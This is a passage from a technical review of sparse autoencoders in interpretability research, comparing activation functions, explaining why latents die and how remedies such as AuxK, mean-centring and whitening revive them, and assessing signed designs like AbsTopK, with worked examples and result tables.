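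Gao and colleagues found that, with 32,768 latents, TopK reconstructed better than ReLU and ProLU at the same L0 and about as well as Gated SAEs. Its advantage over ReLU grew as the SAEs got wider. TopK latents also seemed to have fewer spurious activations. Gao and colleagues generated simple text patterns to predict where each latent fires. The patterns for TopK latents had more than 1.5 times the recall of those for ReLU latents, with only slightly worse precision.

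Finding the k largest values requires a partial sort of all the pre-activations at every step. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a faster approximation in their comparison and found that it gave similar results.

TopK's main weakness is that it uses the same number of active latents for every input. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that fixing only the average would be better. Their SAEs also became too specialised to the k used in training. Allowing a few more latents at test time improved the reconstruction, but allowing many more made it substantially worse. Adding a second error term for the reconstruction with 4k latents, at one eighth of the weight, corrected this but made results at k itself slightly worse.

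BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents per input. For a batch of B inputs, it pools all the pre-activations and keeps the B × k largest, so one input can use more latents than another. This makes an input's code depend on the rest of the batch, which is undesirable after training. Using a fixed threshold, chosen to give the same average L0, removes this dependence and turns the encoder into a form of JumpReLU with one threshold for all latents.

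Gao and colleagues also replaced the activation functions of trained SAEs with TopK or a fixed threshold. For an SAE trained with ReLU, the two replacements gave nearly identical results. Training a ReLU SAE with a weak L1 penalty and then setting its small activations to zero sometimes worked better than training it with a penalty strong enough to reach the same L0. This fits the evidence from Rajamanoharan and colleagues that weakly penalised ReLU SAEs have good dictionaries.

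### The pentagon with a threshold

The pentagon of five feature directions shows what these functions correct and what they don't. When only feature 1 is active, at strength g, latent 1 receives an input of g and its two neighbours each receive 0.309g. With ReLU and a bias of −0.31, latent 1 was 0.31 too low at strengths 0.5, 1 and 2. Here are the results for JumpReLU with two thresholds and for TopK, all without a bias.

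| Strength of feature 1 | JumpReLU, θ = 0.31 | JumpReLU, θ = 0.62 | TopK, k = 1 | TopK, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5, neighbours 0 | All 0 | 0.5, neighbours 0 | 0.5, one neighbour 0.15 |
| 1 | 1, neighbours 0 | 1, neighbours 0 | 1, neighbours 0 | 1, one neighbour 0.31 |
| 2 | 2, neighbours 0.62 each | 2, neighbours 0 | 2, neighbours 0 | 2, one neighbour 0.62 |

JumpReLU removes the shrinkage, so latent 1 has exactly the right value whenever it is active. But neither threshold gives the correct code at all three strengths. A threshold θ has to be below the feature's strength g to let the feature through and at least 0.309g to keep the neighbours out, so it works only for strengths between θ and 3.24θ. The strengths in the table differ by a factor of four, so no single threshold works for all three. A threshold low enough to let weak features through can also let through interference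 from strong ones.

At strength 2, the lower threshold gives a worse reconstruction than ReLU. The two false activations push the output along direction 1 to 2.38. With ReLU, the neighbours are active at only 0.31 each and partly make up for the shrinkage of latent 1, which brings the output to 1.88.

TopK with k = 1 is right at every strength because it compares latents with each other, and latent 1 always has the largest reading. But to choose k = 1, we have to know that exactly one feature is active. With k = 2, TopK must add a false activation, and with k = 1 it can never represent two features at once.

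BatchTopK fails in the same way as a fixed threshold. If the three inputs form one batch and k averages 1, BatchTopK keeps the three largest readings, which are 2, 1 and 0.62. The 0.62 belongs to a neighbour on the strongest input, so the feature at strength 0.5 is dropped.

### How the designs compare in later tests

By 2024, the newer functions clearly outperformed plain ReLU in reconstruction at a given L0. Their ranking relative to each other is less certain. Gao and colleagues found TopK best overall, while Rajamanoharan and colleagues found JumpReLU slightly better, so each group favored the design it was proposing. The differences are small enough that tuning could explain them.

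The true features of the 32-feature model are known, so Bal's comparison on it can show whether better reconstruction also means better directions. The errors and recovery rates are averages over three runs.

| SAE | L0 | Squared error | Represented features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| L1, λ = 0.03 | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 27% |
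| TopK, k = 9 | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| L1, λ = 0.003 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |

Bal describes TopK as ahead at every sparsity level. That is true of reconstruction error, but TopK recovers more features than L1 only in the sparsest pair. In the other two pairs, its error is about nine or ten times lower, yet it recovers no more features than L1, and both do badly. The choice of L0 affected recovery far more than the choice of activation function. Eight dimensions are too few to say much about language models, but the table shows that reconstruction error can be a misleading guide to the quality of the dictionary.

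SAEBench, which covers more than 200 SAEs and eight kinds of evaluation, also found that gains on standard measures such as reconstruction do not reliably lead to better practical performance, according to Bal's summary.

In 2025, Minegishi and others evaluated SAEs on words with several meanings. Cui and colleagues report that ReLU remained competitive with JumpReLU and TopK in this evaluation in the semantic quality of its latents. This is compatible with the reconstruction results because shrinkage lowers a latent's value but doesn't necessarily change which inputs activate it. A ReLU latent can therefore separate two senses of a word even when its values are too small. Shrinkage matters more for putting the reconstruction back into the model, comparing the strengths of different latents or setting an alarm at a particular value.

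## Why some latents never fire, and what revives them

A latent is dead if it does not fire on any input in a stated evaluation window. Dead latents contribute nothing to the reconstruction of those inputs. If 70% of a 32,000-latent dictionary is dead, the SAE has at most 9,600 directions for reconstructing them.

Dead latents became a bigger problem as SAEs grew. In 2023, the SAE that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely had 168 dead latents out of 4,096. A year later, Templeton and others at Anthropic trained SAEs on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and found about 2% of latents dead in the SAE with one million latents and about 65% in the one with 34 million. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die in tests without countermeasures, but 7% were dead in the 16-million-latent SAE they trained with countermeasures.

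Width can't be the only cause of dead latents, because SAEs of the same size have very different shares of them on different models. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, by Elana Simon, Etowah Adams and James Zou, compares identical TopK SAEs on models of language, images, proteins and genomes. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. On ESM3, a protein language model, the share ranged from under 20% to over 80% depending on the layer.

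### How a latent gets stuck

Let r = x − x̂ be the residual. When latent i fires on an input, the standard loss gives these gradients:

- encoder row: (λ − 2 d_i · r)(x − b_dec)
- encoder bias: λ − 2 d_i · r
- dictionary direction: −2 z_i r

When a latent's pre-activation is negative, the gradients for its encoder weights, encoder bias and decoder vector are all zero. The two encoder gradients vanish because ReLU is flat below zero, and the decoder gradient vanishes because the activation z_i is zero. This does no harm if it happens on one input, since the latent still gets gradients from other inputs in the batch. But if the pre-activation is negative on every input, the latent's own parameters never change.

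The latent from the earlier example, with w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1, fires only on inputs beyond a line 1 unit from the baseline. If every input lies within 1 unit of the baseline, the latent is dead, and further training does not move its line.

A dead ReLU latent gets no gradient, so only changes to parameters elsewhere in the SAE can revive it. The most important of these is the decoder bias, b_dec, because changing it shifts every input relative to the boundary where the latent starts to fire. A TopK latent can be dead even when its pre-activations are positive, if k other latents always have larger ones. It also gets no gradient, but it can fire again if the other latents' pre-activations fall.

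### Rare latents and dead latents

A latent that fires on a fraction p of inputs has probability (1 − p)^N of not firing on any of N inputs. If it fires on one input in 100,000, that probability is 90% for 10,000 inputs, 37% for 100,000 and 0.005% for a million. Death rates from different projects are therefore hard to compare unless they were measured over the same number of inputs. Simon and colleagues use 100,000 held-out inputs because their counts levelled off at about that number.

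In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. With BatchTopK, more latents counted as dead at an L0 of 15 than at higher values of L0. These latents still fired occasionally, but much too rarely to show up in the window used to identify dead latents.

Even the rarest true feature here is active on about one sample in 2,000, so a latent that can go a million samples without firing isn't detecting any of them. On a language model, one could argue that such a latent detects a very rare feature, but here Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that training had settled into a poor solution.

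### A large mean in the activations

In the worst cases Simon and colleagues studied, most latents were dead before training began. Some entries of the activation vector had large values that barely changed between inputs.

Suppose an activation vector has 4,096 entries. One is always 1,000, and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A new SAE has biases of zero and random encoder rows of length 1, so a typical weight is about 1/64 in size. The constant entry shifts a typical latent's pre-activation by about 16, up or down, on every input. The other entries add variation with a standard deviation of only about 1, so a latent with a shift of −16 has essentially no chance of firing.

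This is the split from the earlier discussion of the bias, where the shift w · μ has a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d across random latents. The signal is the rest of the pre-activation, w · (x − μ). If σ is the vector of the entries' standard deviations, the signal typically varies across inputs by ‖σ‖/√d. The ratio of the two is

γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖

which is 15.6 in the example.

To find the death rate, we need to know how far the signal can reach. If it is Gaussian, the largest of N values is about C standard deviations above zero, where Φ(C) = 1 − 1/N. For 100,000 inputs, C is about 4.26. A latent is dead if its shift is below −C‖σ‖/√d. The shifts are also approximately Gaussian, so the fraction of latents below that point is

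death rate = Φ(−C‖σ‖/‖μ‖) = Φ(−C/γ)

The formula's result depends on the window length, but not on the number of dimensions, which cancels, or the number of latents. At γ = 5, it gives 27% for a window of 1,000 inputs, 20% for 100,000 and 17% for a million.

TopK raises the death rate much further, because a latent must also be among the k largest on at least one input. When γ is large, the signals are too small to change the order of the latents, so the k latents with the largest shifts win every time. With m latents, another latent survives only if its signal can lift it above the shift that a fraction k/m of latents exceed. This changes the formula to

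death rate ≈ Φ(t − C/γ), where t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/m)

For k = 64 and m = 8,192, t is 2.42. The two formulas give these rates.

| γ | Dead under ReLU | Dead under TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0% | 3% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| Very large | 50% | 99.2% |

The TopK approximation is loose when γ is below about 3, so the 3% is only a rough figure. The ReLU rate can't exceed 50%, because half of all random rows point towards the mean. But many of the latents that point towards the mean are also of little use. At γ = 15, 39% of latents never fire, another 39% fire on practically every input, and the remaining 22% respond to what the input contains.

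Simon and colleagues tested the formulas on untrained SAEs for 454 layers from 19 models. The rank correlation of γ was 0.82 with the share of latents whose pre-activations were always negative and 0.89 with the share that were never among the top k. The formulas can also predict the death rate itself closely. AlphaFold3 and one layer of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15, and their SAEs started with about 98% of latents dead, as the TopK formula predicts.

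These correlations depend on how one measures γ. Simon and colleagues first normalise each activation vector, since a few very long vectors would otherwise inflate ‖σ‖. Without this step, the correlation across the layers of the image model DINOv3-7B was −0.61. The Gaussian assumption also fails on some layers. On layer 29 of ESM3, the largest signal among 100,000 inputs was typically 8.0 standard deviations instead of the 4.3 expected for a Gaussian, so some latents that the formula classifies as dead did fire.

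### Activations that vary in only a few directions

Some latents almost never rank among the k largest that TopK keeps, even when the activations have a mean of zero. Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, has activation vectors with 4,096 entries, but four directions account for 99% of their variance. A latent whose encoder row happens to align with those directions has a widely varying pre-activation, so TopK often keeps it. The other latents have pre-activations close to zero and are almost never kept. Subtracting the centre of the data from Evo1's activations only reduced the share of latents dead at the start of training from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training.

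This cause applies only when latents compete. With zero mean and zero bias, a plain ReLU latent is positive on about half of all inputs, however little its pre-activation varies.

### Why training repairs the damage slowly

Training can revive latents that start out dead, but the two kinds of dead latent recover at very different speeds. Simon and colleagues tracked both kinds on synthetic data with γ = 20. Latents that were dead because others outranked them in the TopK selection revived within about 200,000 steps. At first, the latents most aligned with the mean filled the top k. Once those latents had learned to reconstruct the mean, their values fell and others could enter the top k.

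The same fall pushed some live latents below zero, where they got stuck. These new deaths offset about half of the revivals at γ = 20 and nearly all of them at γ = 30. The number of dead latents can therefore look constant while many latents are dying and reviving.

Latents with permanently negative pre-activations recover only as b_dec approaches the mean, which removes the shift in their pre-activations. When Simon and colleagues held b_dec fixed, none of these latents recovered. When b_dec could learn, recovery time depended strongly on γ. With γ at 5 or less, b_dec reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps. With γ at 30 or more, b_dec had covered only 50% to 70% of the distance after two million steps, and 75% to 90% of latents were still dead.

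The other latents cause part of the delay. They can also reconstruct the mean, and they learn to do so faster because the gradient of an encoder weight is multiplied by the input, while that of a bias is not. Little error then remains to push b_dec toward the mean. With every other parameter frozen, b_dec reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps at γ = 20. In normal training, it had reached only 87% after a million steps.

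The absolute size of the mean also matters, because Adam, the optimiser that most SAE projects use, changes a parameter by only roughly the learning rate at each step. At a learning rate of 0.001, the highest in Simon and colleagues' sweep, 100,000 steps can move an entry of b_dec by only about 100. AlphaFold3's mean has a length of about 80,000, and after 100,000 steps b_dec had covered less than 0.3% of that distance. The ESM3 layer with the same γ has a mean of length 500. After the same amount of training, its death rate had fallen from 98% to 83%, while AlphaFold3's was still 98%.

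### Latents that die during training

A latent can also fire at first and die later in training. The L1 penalty pushes a latent's bias down whenever the latent fires, and only the reconstruction error can push it back up. Both gradients become zero once the latent stops firing. Training can therefore correct a bias that is too high, but not one that a single step has pushed so low that the latent never fires.

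Simon and colleagues showed that an L1 penalty can cause latents to die in ReLU SAEs trained on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. They centred the data, so no latents were dead at the start, but about 80% died during training with an L1 coefficient of 0.1. Introducing the penalty gradually can avoid this. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased it from zero over the first third of training and had no trouble with dead latents in their L1 SAEs.

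Large learning rates can cause similar overshoots, though the evidence in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death* is inconsistent. The text reports death rates of over 90% from the learning rate alone, with or without centring, but the caption for the same experiment gives rates below 6% for centred SAEs at every learning rate tested.

Adam can make these overshoots worse. It divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes, which decays towards zero while a latent is inactive. With the usual settings, the first gradient after a long inactive period produces a step about three times the learning rate, and momentum over the following steps brings the total movement to about 30 times the learning rate. One rare firing can therefore make a latent inactive again. Wang and others (2025) reduced the number of latents that die this way by using SparseAdam,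 which updates a latent's running averages only when its gradient is nonzero.

### Overlapping directions as a rival explanation

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute latents that never fire to overlap between dictionary directions. Their analysis starts from the lasso. The encoder tries to compute the lasso's best code in one pass, but that code can change abruptly when directions overlap heavily.

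If two latents have unit-length directions 5 degrees apart, the best code for an input equal to the first direction uses only latent 1, and the best code for an input equal to the second uses only latent 2. The two inputs are 0.087 apart, but with a small sparsity penalty their codes differ by about 1.4, or 16 times as much. If the directions were at right angles, the code would change by no more than the input. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that a one-layer encoder cannot reproduce such abrupt changes, and that some latents' pre-activations stay permanently below zero as a result.

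Their remedy, the adaptive elastic net, changes the penalty:

loss = ½‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁(w_1 z_1 + … + w_m z_m) + λ₂‖z‖²

The squared term makes the best code change more gradually, because it favours spreading activation across similar latents. The weight w_i depends on how active latent i has recently been compared with the most active 5% of latents. In the language-model experiments, it is the square root of the ratio of that group's average activity to the latent's own, clipped to between 0.01 and 10. A latent with a hundredth of the group's activity therefore gets ten times the normal penalty, while a very active one gets a small penalty and shrinks less.

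The first tests of the design used artificial data with 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions, 16 of them active at a time. In the hardest version, all the directions shared a component, so any two had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Other tests used SAEs trained on Pythia-70M and Llama 3.1 8B. In the table, AEN stands for adaptive elastic net, and the last two columns give explained variance.

| Data | L0 | Dead, TopK | Dead, AEN | Explained, TopK | Explained, AEN |
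|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, high overlap | about 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% | 0.470 | 0.507 |
| Artificial, high overlap | about 32 | 96.5% | 41.0% | 0.547 | 0.665 |
| Pythia-70M | about 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.680 | 0.632 |
| Pythia-70M | about 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

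The adaptive elastic net usually leaves fewer dead latents than TopK, but this is weak evidence that unstable L1 solutions cause dead latents. TopK has no L1 penalty, so that instability can't be the direct cause of its dead latents. The TopK SAEs were also trained without the AuxK loss, the standard way to prevent dead latents in this design.

Another problem with the artificial data is that all the directions share a component, which gives the activations a large mean. If the 16 active features all have strength 1, γ is about 12. The formulas of Simon and colleagues then predict that 96% of latents are dead at the start under TopK with k = 16, and 36% under a plain ReLU. Chaudhry and colleagues measured 97.7% for TopK and 41% for their own design, which uses a ReLU. The agreement may be partly luck, since the calculation assumes equal strengths and untrained encoders. Still, a large mean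 could account for most of the result, and their encoder, as they write it, doesn't subtract b_dec, so it has no shared bias that could learn the mean. The experiment can't separate the effect of the mean from that of overlap, but repeating it with centred data would.

It is also unclear why the adaptive elastic net helps. Chaudhry and colleagues credit its weights, which they describe in one passage as penalising very active latents more. But their formula penalises quiet latents more, which should kill more of them, and for this reason they apply the weights only after a warm-up period. The squared term is a more likely cause, because it favours spreading activity over more latents.

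On Llama, the extra live latents did not improve the reconstruction. At an L0 of about 32, the adaptive elastic net had about 58,000 live latents and explained 20% of the variance, while TopK had about 16,000 and explained 50%. Chaudhry and colleagues present this as a different trade-off between using the dictionary and reconstructing the input. They also suggest that some of the remaining latents are dead because training was short, since 400 million tokens may not contain enough examples of very specialised features.

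### Giving dead latents something to learn from

The earliest remedy for dead latents in language-model SAEs was resampling, which Bricken and colleagues used in 2023. At four points in training, they looked for latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. They then drew inputs at random, favouring those that the SAE reconstructed badly. They set each dead latent's dictionary direction to one of these inputs, scaled to length 1, and its encoder row to a shorter copy. They also set its bias to zero and cleared the optimiser's running averages for it. The latent was then likely to fire on inputs similar to the one it had been given, where it could reduce a large reconstruction error.

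Resampling can in principle help a dead latent regardless of why it died, but it doesn't remove the cause, so the latent may die again. Neither Simon and colleagues nor Chaudhry and colleagues trained an SAE with resampling, so their results don't show how well it would work on the hardest models.

Ghost gradients, which Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton of Anthropic proposed in January 2024, act at every step instead of at intervals:

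1. Compute the error that the live latents leave.
2. Run the dead latents with an exponential in place of ReLU, so that even a negative pre-activation gives a positive output and a gradient.
3. Scale their combined output to half the length of the error.
4. Add a loss for the difference between this output and the error.

Simon and colleagues found that ghost gradients partly prevented deaths from a strong L1 penalty, but not those from a large mean. They suspect the exponential is the reason. At a pre-activation of −16, it is about 0.0000001, so the latent receives almost no gradient.

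AuxK, from Gao and colleagues, is the usual choice for TopK and BatchTopK. It also trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones, but uses only the dead latents with the largest pre-activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use at most half as many dead latents as there are dimensions, and reduce the weight of the AuxK loss when few latents are dead. In their tests, AuxK still left some latents dead at low L0.

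Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that dead latents were a worse problem in Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own. Ordinary AuxK trains every dead latent on the error of the whole SAE, but a latent in the smallest part, which has 128 latents, has to help reduce that part's much larger error. They gave each part its own auxiliary loss, which reduced the number of dead latents but did not eliminate them.

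AuxK applies a ReLU to the dead latents, so one whose pre-activation is always negative still gets no gradient. Simon and colleagues found that latents that lost the TopK competition came back about as fast without AuxK, but AuxK kept some of them from falling below zero while the others' values declined. At a γ of 10 to 20, latents that fell below zero during training made up a large share of the lasting deaths, so AuxK made a big difference. At 30 or more, it helped much less because most dead latents had been below zero from the start.

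### Changing the centre and the spread of the data

Mean-centring removes the shift by setting b_dec to the centre of the activations before training, so that every latent starts with pre-activations spread around zero. This adds no computation at run time. Bricken and colleagues did it in 2023, but later Anthropic releases left it out. Bouchacourt and Brison use it in *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) for SAEs on embeddings of medical texts. Anthropic's 2025 method of choosing each latent's starting bias to give a target firing rate should have a similar effect, because the bias then cancels that latent's shift.

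The choice of centre can matter a lot. The ordinary mean and the geometric median were nearly the same on 15 of the 19 models that Simon and colleagues studied. On the other four, a few tokens with enormous activations pulled the mean away from the rest of the data. These are the initial death rates at the layer of each model where the choice mattered most.

| Model | No centring | Ordinary mean | Geometric median |
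|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

Whitening is a remedy for activations that vary in only a few directions. It rotates the centred data to its directions of greatest variance and rescales each to a variance of 1, so that no latent has an advantage because of where its encoder row points. Simon and colleagues found that partial whitening was enough on Evo1. Raising each direction's variance to the power 0.4, instead of making all the variances equal, brought the initial death rate to zero.

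But whitening also changes what the SAE is trained to reconstruct. An error in a direction that originally had almost no variance counts as much as an error in the direction that had the most. This may be an improvement, since Saraswatula and Klindt (2025) found that whitening led to better latents on SAEBench. However, it could also make the SAE use latents to reconstruct noise.

Active Subspace Initialization avoids this drawback because it doesn't change the data. It starts the encoder rows and dictionary directions within the subspace where the data varies most. Wang and others developed it for the outputs of attention layers, where a thousand or more directions carry comparable variance. On Evo1 it worked only when confined to one or two directions, which defeats the purpose of a wide dictionary.

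Simon and colleagues recommend whitening when the effective rank of the activations, a measure of how many directions share the variance, is below about 2% of the number of dimensions. This rule catches every case in their data where many latents are still dead after centring, but it also flags some where few are. Eight of the models they list have a layer below the limit. After centring, 21% to 73% of latents were dead in five of these models, and at most 2.3% were dead in the other three.

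These are the main before-and-after results for the remedies that Simon and colleagues tested with TopK.

| Remedy | Model and stage | Dead before | Dead after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuxK | ESM3, after training | about 75% | about 25% |
| Mean-centring | ESM3, after training | about 75% | near 0% |
| Mean-centring | AlphaFold3, at the start | 98% | under 5% |
| Mean-centring | Evo1, at the start | 96% | 73% |
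| Whitening | Evo1, at the start | 96% | 0% |

The choice of remedy matters less for language models. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on all the language models in their comparison, although ModernBERT had many dead latents at the start. But these models were all small by current standards, and none of the SAEs had close to a million latents, so the results don't explain why 65% of the latents in Anthropic's widest 2024 SAE were dead.

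### Whether revived latents are useful

A latent can fire without being useful. The best evidence that firing latents can be useful comes from ESM3, where Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological properties of proteins matched at least one latent with an F1 score above 0.7.

| Width | Without centring | With centring |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

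Centring the smallest SAE added 39 properties, while making the uncentred SAE four times as wide added only 12. On artificial data with γ = 40, centring raised the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest dictionary direction from 0.38 to 0.97.

These comparisons are between whole SAEs. The centred SAE's latents were mostly alive from the start, so its results don't show how good a latent is after AuxK or resampling has revived it. Some of the gain may also come from the latents that were never dead, since they no longer use capacity to reconstruct the mean.

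Other results show that a low death rate does not guarantee quality. Rescaling ESM3's activation vectors to a common length, without centring them, reduced the death rate from about 75% to 20%, but the SAE matched fewer biological properties than before. JumpReLU SAEs with centring had no dead latents on Evo1 and AlphaFold3, but their L0 was above 640, ten times the target, so their codes lacked much of the sparsity that was supposed to make them readable.

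Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found an even clearer case in Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. These SAEs never had a dead latent in any setting and had the best reconstructions in the benchmark, but their latents matched the true features poorly. When they packed the features into fewer dimensions, which increases interference, reconstruction improved but the matches got worse, because the latents were partly fitting the interference.

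## What is lost when latents cannot be negative

Even in an SAE without dead latents, ReLU removes the negative half of each latent's range. This does no harm if every feature is either absent or present to some degree. But some quantities may vary in both directions from a neutral value, as sentiment does, and a non-negative latent can represent only one of those directions.

### The case for non-negative codes

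Text cannot contain a negative amount of Arabic script, so zero and the positive numbers describe that feature completely. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, calls non-negativity a common but non-essential choice and gives much the same reason for it, that each component should contribute in only one direction.

Non-negativity also removes an ambiguity of sign. With signed values, flipping both a latent's value and its dictionary direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged. One training run may therefore produce a latent that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman", and the next run the reverse, so anyone who uses the latent has to check which concept is positive. They also have to explain two sets of inputs for each signed latent, those that make it positive and those that make it negative, so halving the number of latents doesn't necessarily halve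 the work of interpreting them.

Non-negative parts are supposed to add up without cancelling. Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung used this idea in 1999 to learn the parts of objects from images, where pixel values can't be negative either. An SAE benefits less because only its code has to be non-negative. Its dictionary directions can have negative entries, so two active latents with opposite directions still cancel.

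### A quantity that varies in both directions

Suppose all the activation vectors lie on one line through the baseline b_dec, with some on each side of b_dec. A latent whose dictionary direction runs along the line can reconstruct only the vectors on its own side, because multiplying a direction by a non-negative number cannot reverse it. Reconstructing the rest requires a second latent with the opposite direction, and the two directions form an antipodal pair.

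The SAE could avoid the pair by moving the baseline to one end of the data, so that every input lies on the same side. Dorrell uses a one-dimensional model with a complete solution to explain why antipodal pairs appear instead. The result follows from the standard loss, with unit-length directions, an ideal encoder and the penalty written as 2λ. For an input at position s and a baseline at b, the pair's best values are max(s − b − λ, 0) and max(b − s − λ, 0). The loss is then

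2λ|s − b| − λ² if |s − b| > λ, and (s − b)² otherwise

With a small λ, this is nearly proportional to the input's distance from the baseline. The average distance is smallest when the baseline is the median, which has half the inputs on each side.

As an example, let s be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, all equally common, and let λ be 0.1.

| Design | Best baseline | Average loss | Average L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
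| One non-negative latent | −1.6 | 0.360 | 0.8 |
| Antipodal pair | 0 | 0.232 | 0.8 |
| One signed latent | 0 | 0.232 | 0.8 |

The pair has a lower loss than the single non-negative latent because its values are measured from the middle rather than from near the bottom, so they are smaller and incur a smaller penalty. It matches the signed latent on loss and L0 because its two latents are never active at the same time. Its only drawback is that it takes up two dictionary entries instead of one.

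A pair of latents isn't always best. If a quantity is at the bottom of its range on at least half of all inputs, its median is also at the bottom, so the latent for values below the median never fires. Ordinary sparse features are like this because they are absent from most tokens. If a quantity is 0 on 90% of inputs and splits the rest evenly between 1 and −1, each latent in its pair fires on 5% of inputs. If a quantity spreads smoothly around its median, each latent fires on nearly half of all inputs.

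That last case produces dense latents, which fire on a large share of inputs. In 2025, Sun and others found dense latents with opposite directions in SAEs trained on language models. If Dorrell is right, the training objective alone can produce such pairs wherever the activations vary widely along one line, so a pair is not evidence that the model has two separate concepts. However, the calculation above assumes an L1 penalty. Under TopK, an active latent takes up one of the k places whatever its value, so a single latent that is always on takes up about as many places as a dense pair. Something else would have to explain why a TopK SAE learns the pair instead.

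### Keeping the largest absolute values

AbsTopK drops the non-negativity constraint from TopK. It keeps the k pre-activations with the largest absolute values, along with their signs, and sets the rest to zero. For the pre-activations 3.1, −0.4, 0.6 and −2.0 with k = 2, TopK gives (3.1, 0, 0.6, 0) and AbsTopK gives (3.1, 0, 0, −2.0).

*AbsTopK* argues for allowing negative latents based on the view that models represent many concepts as axes with two meaningful ends. The classic evidence is word arithmetic, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". If a concept can be positive or negative along one direction, a non-negative SAE must either split it between two latents or miss one end, a fault the paper calls fragmentation. Its example is a latent that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

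TopK can reproduce an AbsTopK code exactly if it has twice as many latents. The second half of the latents uses the encoder rows, biases and dictionary directions of the first half with their signs reversed. Each pre-activation u then appears as both u and −u, and the k largest of these are the k largest absolute values. The reconstruction and the number of active latents are the same, so the only advantage of the signed code is that it needs half as many latents.

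The experiments compared AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU on two layers each of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Every SAE had 16 times as many latents as the activation vector has entries. AbsTopK, whose latents can be negative, therefore had twice as many signed directions available, and the experiments did not adjust for this. The codes were also fairly dense, with k at about a tenth of the vector's length, or 256 on Qwen3-4B.

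AbsTopK usually reconstructed the activations better and did less damage to the models' predictions. The researchers also ran six tests from SAEBench on all eight layers. AbsTopK won 40 of the 48 comparisons, tied one and lost seven, although the researchers describe it as better across the whole suite. On one Pythia layer, for instance, AbsTopK scored 0.57 on sparse probing, which measures how well a few latents can classify text, while JumpReLU scored 0.62.

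AbsTopK did better on every layer in only two of the tests. One measures whether removing chosen latents stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue, and the other measures whether removing a concept's latents affects only that concept. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues preferred other evaluations in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) because an audit earlier that year had raised doubts about the reliability of these two.

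The researchers also tried to make the two larger models refuse harmful requests without losing general knowledge. Besides the SAEs, they tested difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on examples without a concept from the average on examples with it. This method needs labelled examples but gives a two-sided axis directly. Each cell shows the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, followed by the score on HarmBench, a safety test. Higher is better on both.

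| Model and layer | No steering | TopK | AbsTopK | Difference-in-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 18 | 77.3 / 17.0 | 75.2 / 78.2 | 75.9 / 81.3 | 75.8 / 80.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, 20 | 77.3 / 17.0 | 75.0 / 77.0 | 76.4 / 79.0 | 76.4 / 80.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 | 52.2 / 19.0 | 49.1 / 69.8 | 51.3 / 70.2 | 51.0 / 70.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 16 | 52.2 / 19.0 | 48.5 / 70.2 | 51.0 / 71.7 | 50.8 / 72.0 |

AbsTopK beat TopK on both scores every time, by up to 2.5 points on MMLU and 3.1 on HarmBench. It was within one point of difference-in-means throughout, a good result for a method that uses no labels. But the results have no error margins, and a TopK SAE of twice the width might have done as well.

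### A Gated SAE with signs

Wieciech and colleagues compared different widths. Their sign-aware gated SAE extends the Gated SAE, which computes whether a latent is active separately from its size. For each latent, let t be the dot product of its dictionary direction with x − b_dec. The gate is αt + β, where α and β are learned. The latent is positive if the gate is above a learned threshold, negative if it is below the negative of a second threshold, and exactly zero in between. The latent's size is computed from t with a separate scale, so the sparsity penalty on the gate doesn't shrink it.

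The second threshold was unnecessary because changing β can make any two thresholds equal without changing the output. Using separate scales for positive and negative values also did not help on language-model activations.

Results on artificial data match the exact equivalence between signed and double-width codes. The data had 128 axes in 512 dimensions. Each axis was active on 5% of inputs and had a positive value on 70% of those inputs.

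| SAE | Latents | L0 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | 128 | 9.4 | 0.0130 |
| Gated | 256 | 9.2 | 0.0100 |
| Sign-aware | 128 | 9.2 | 0.0100 |

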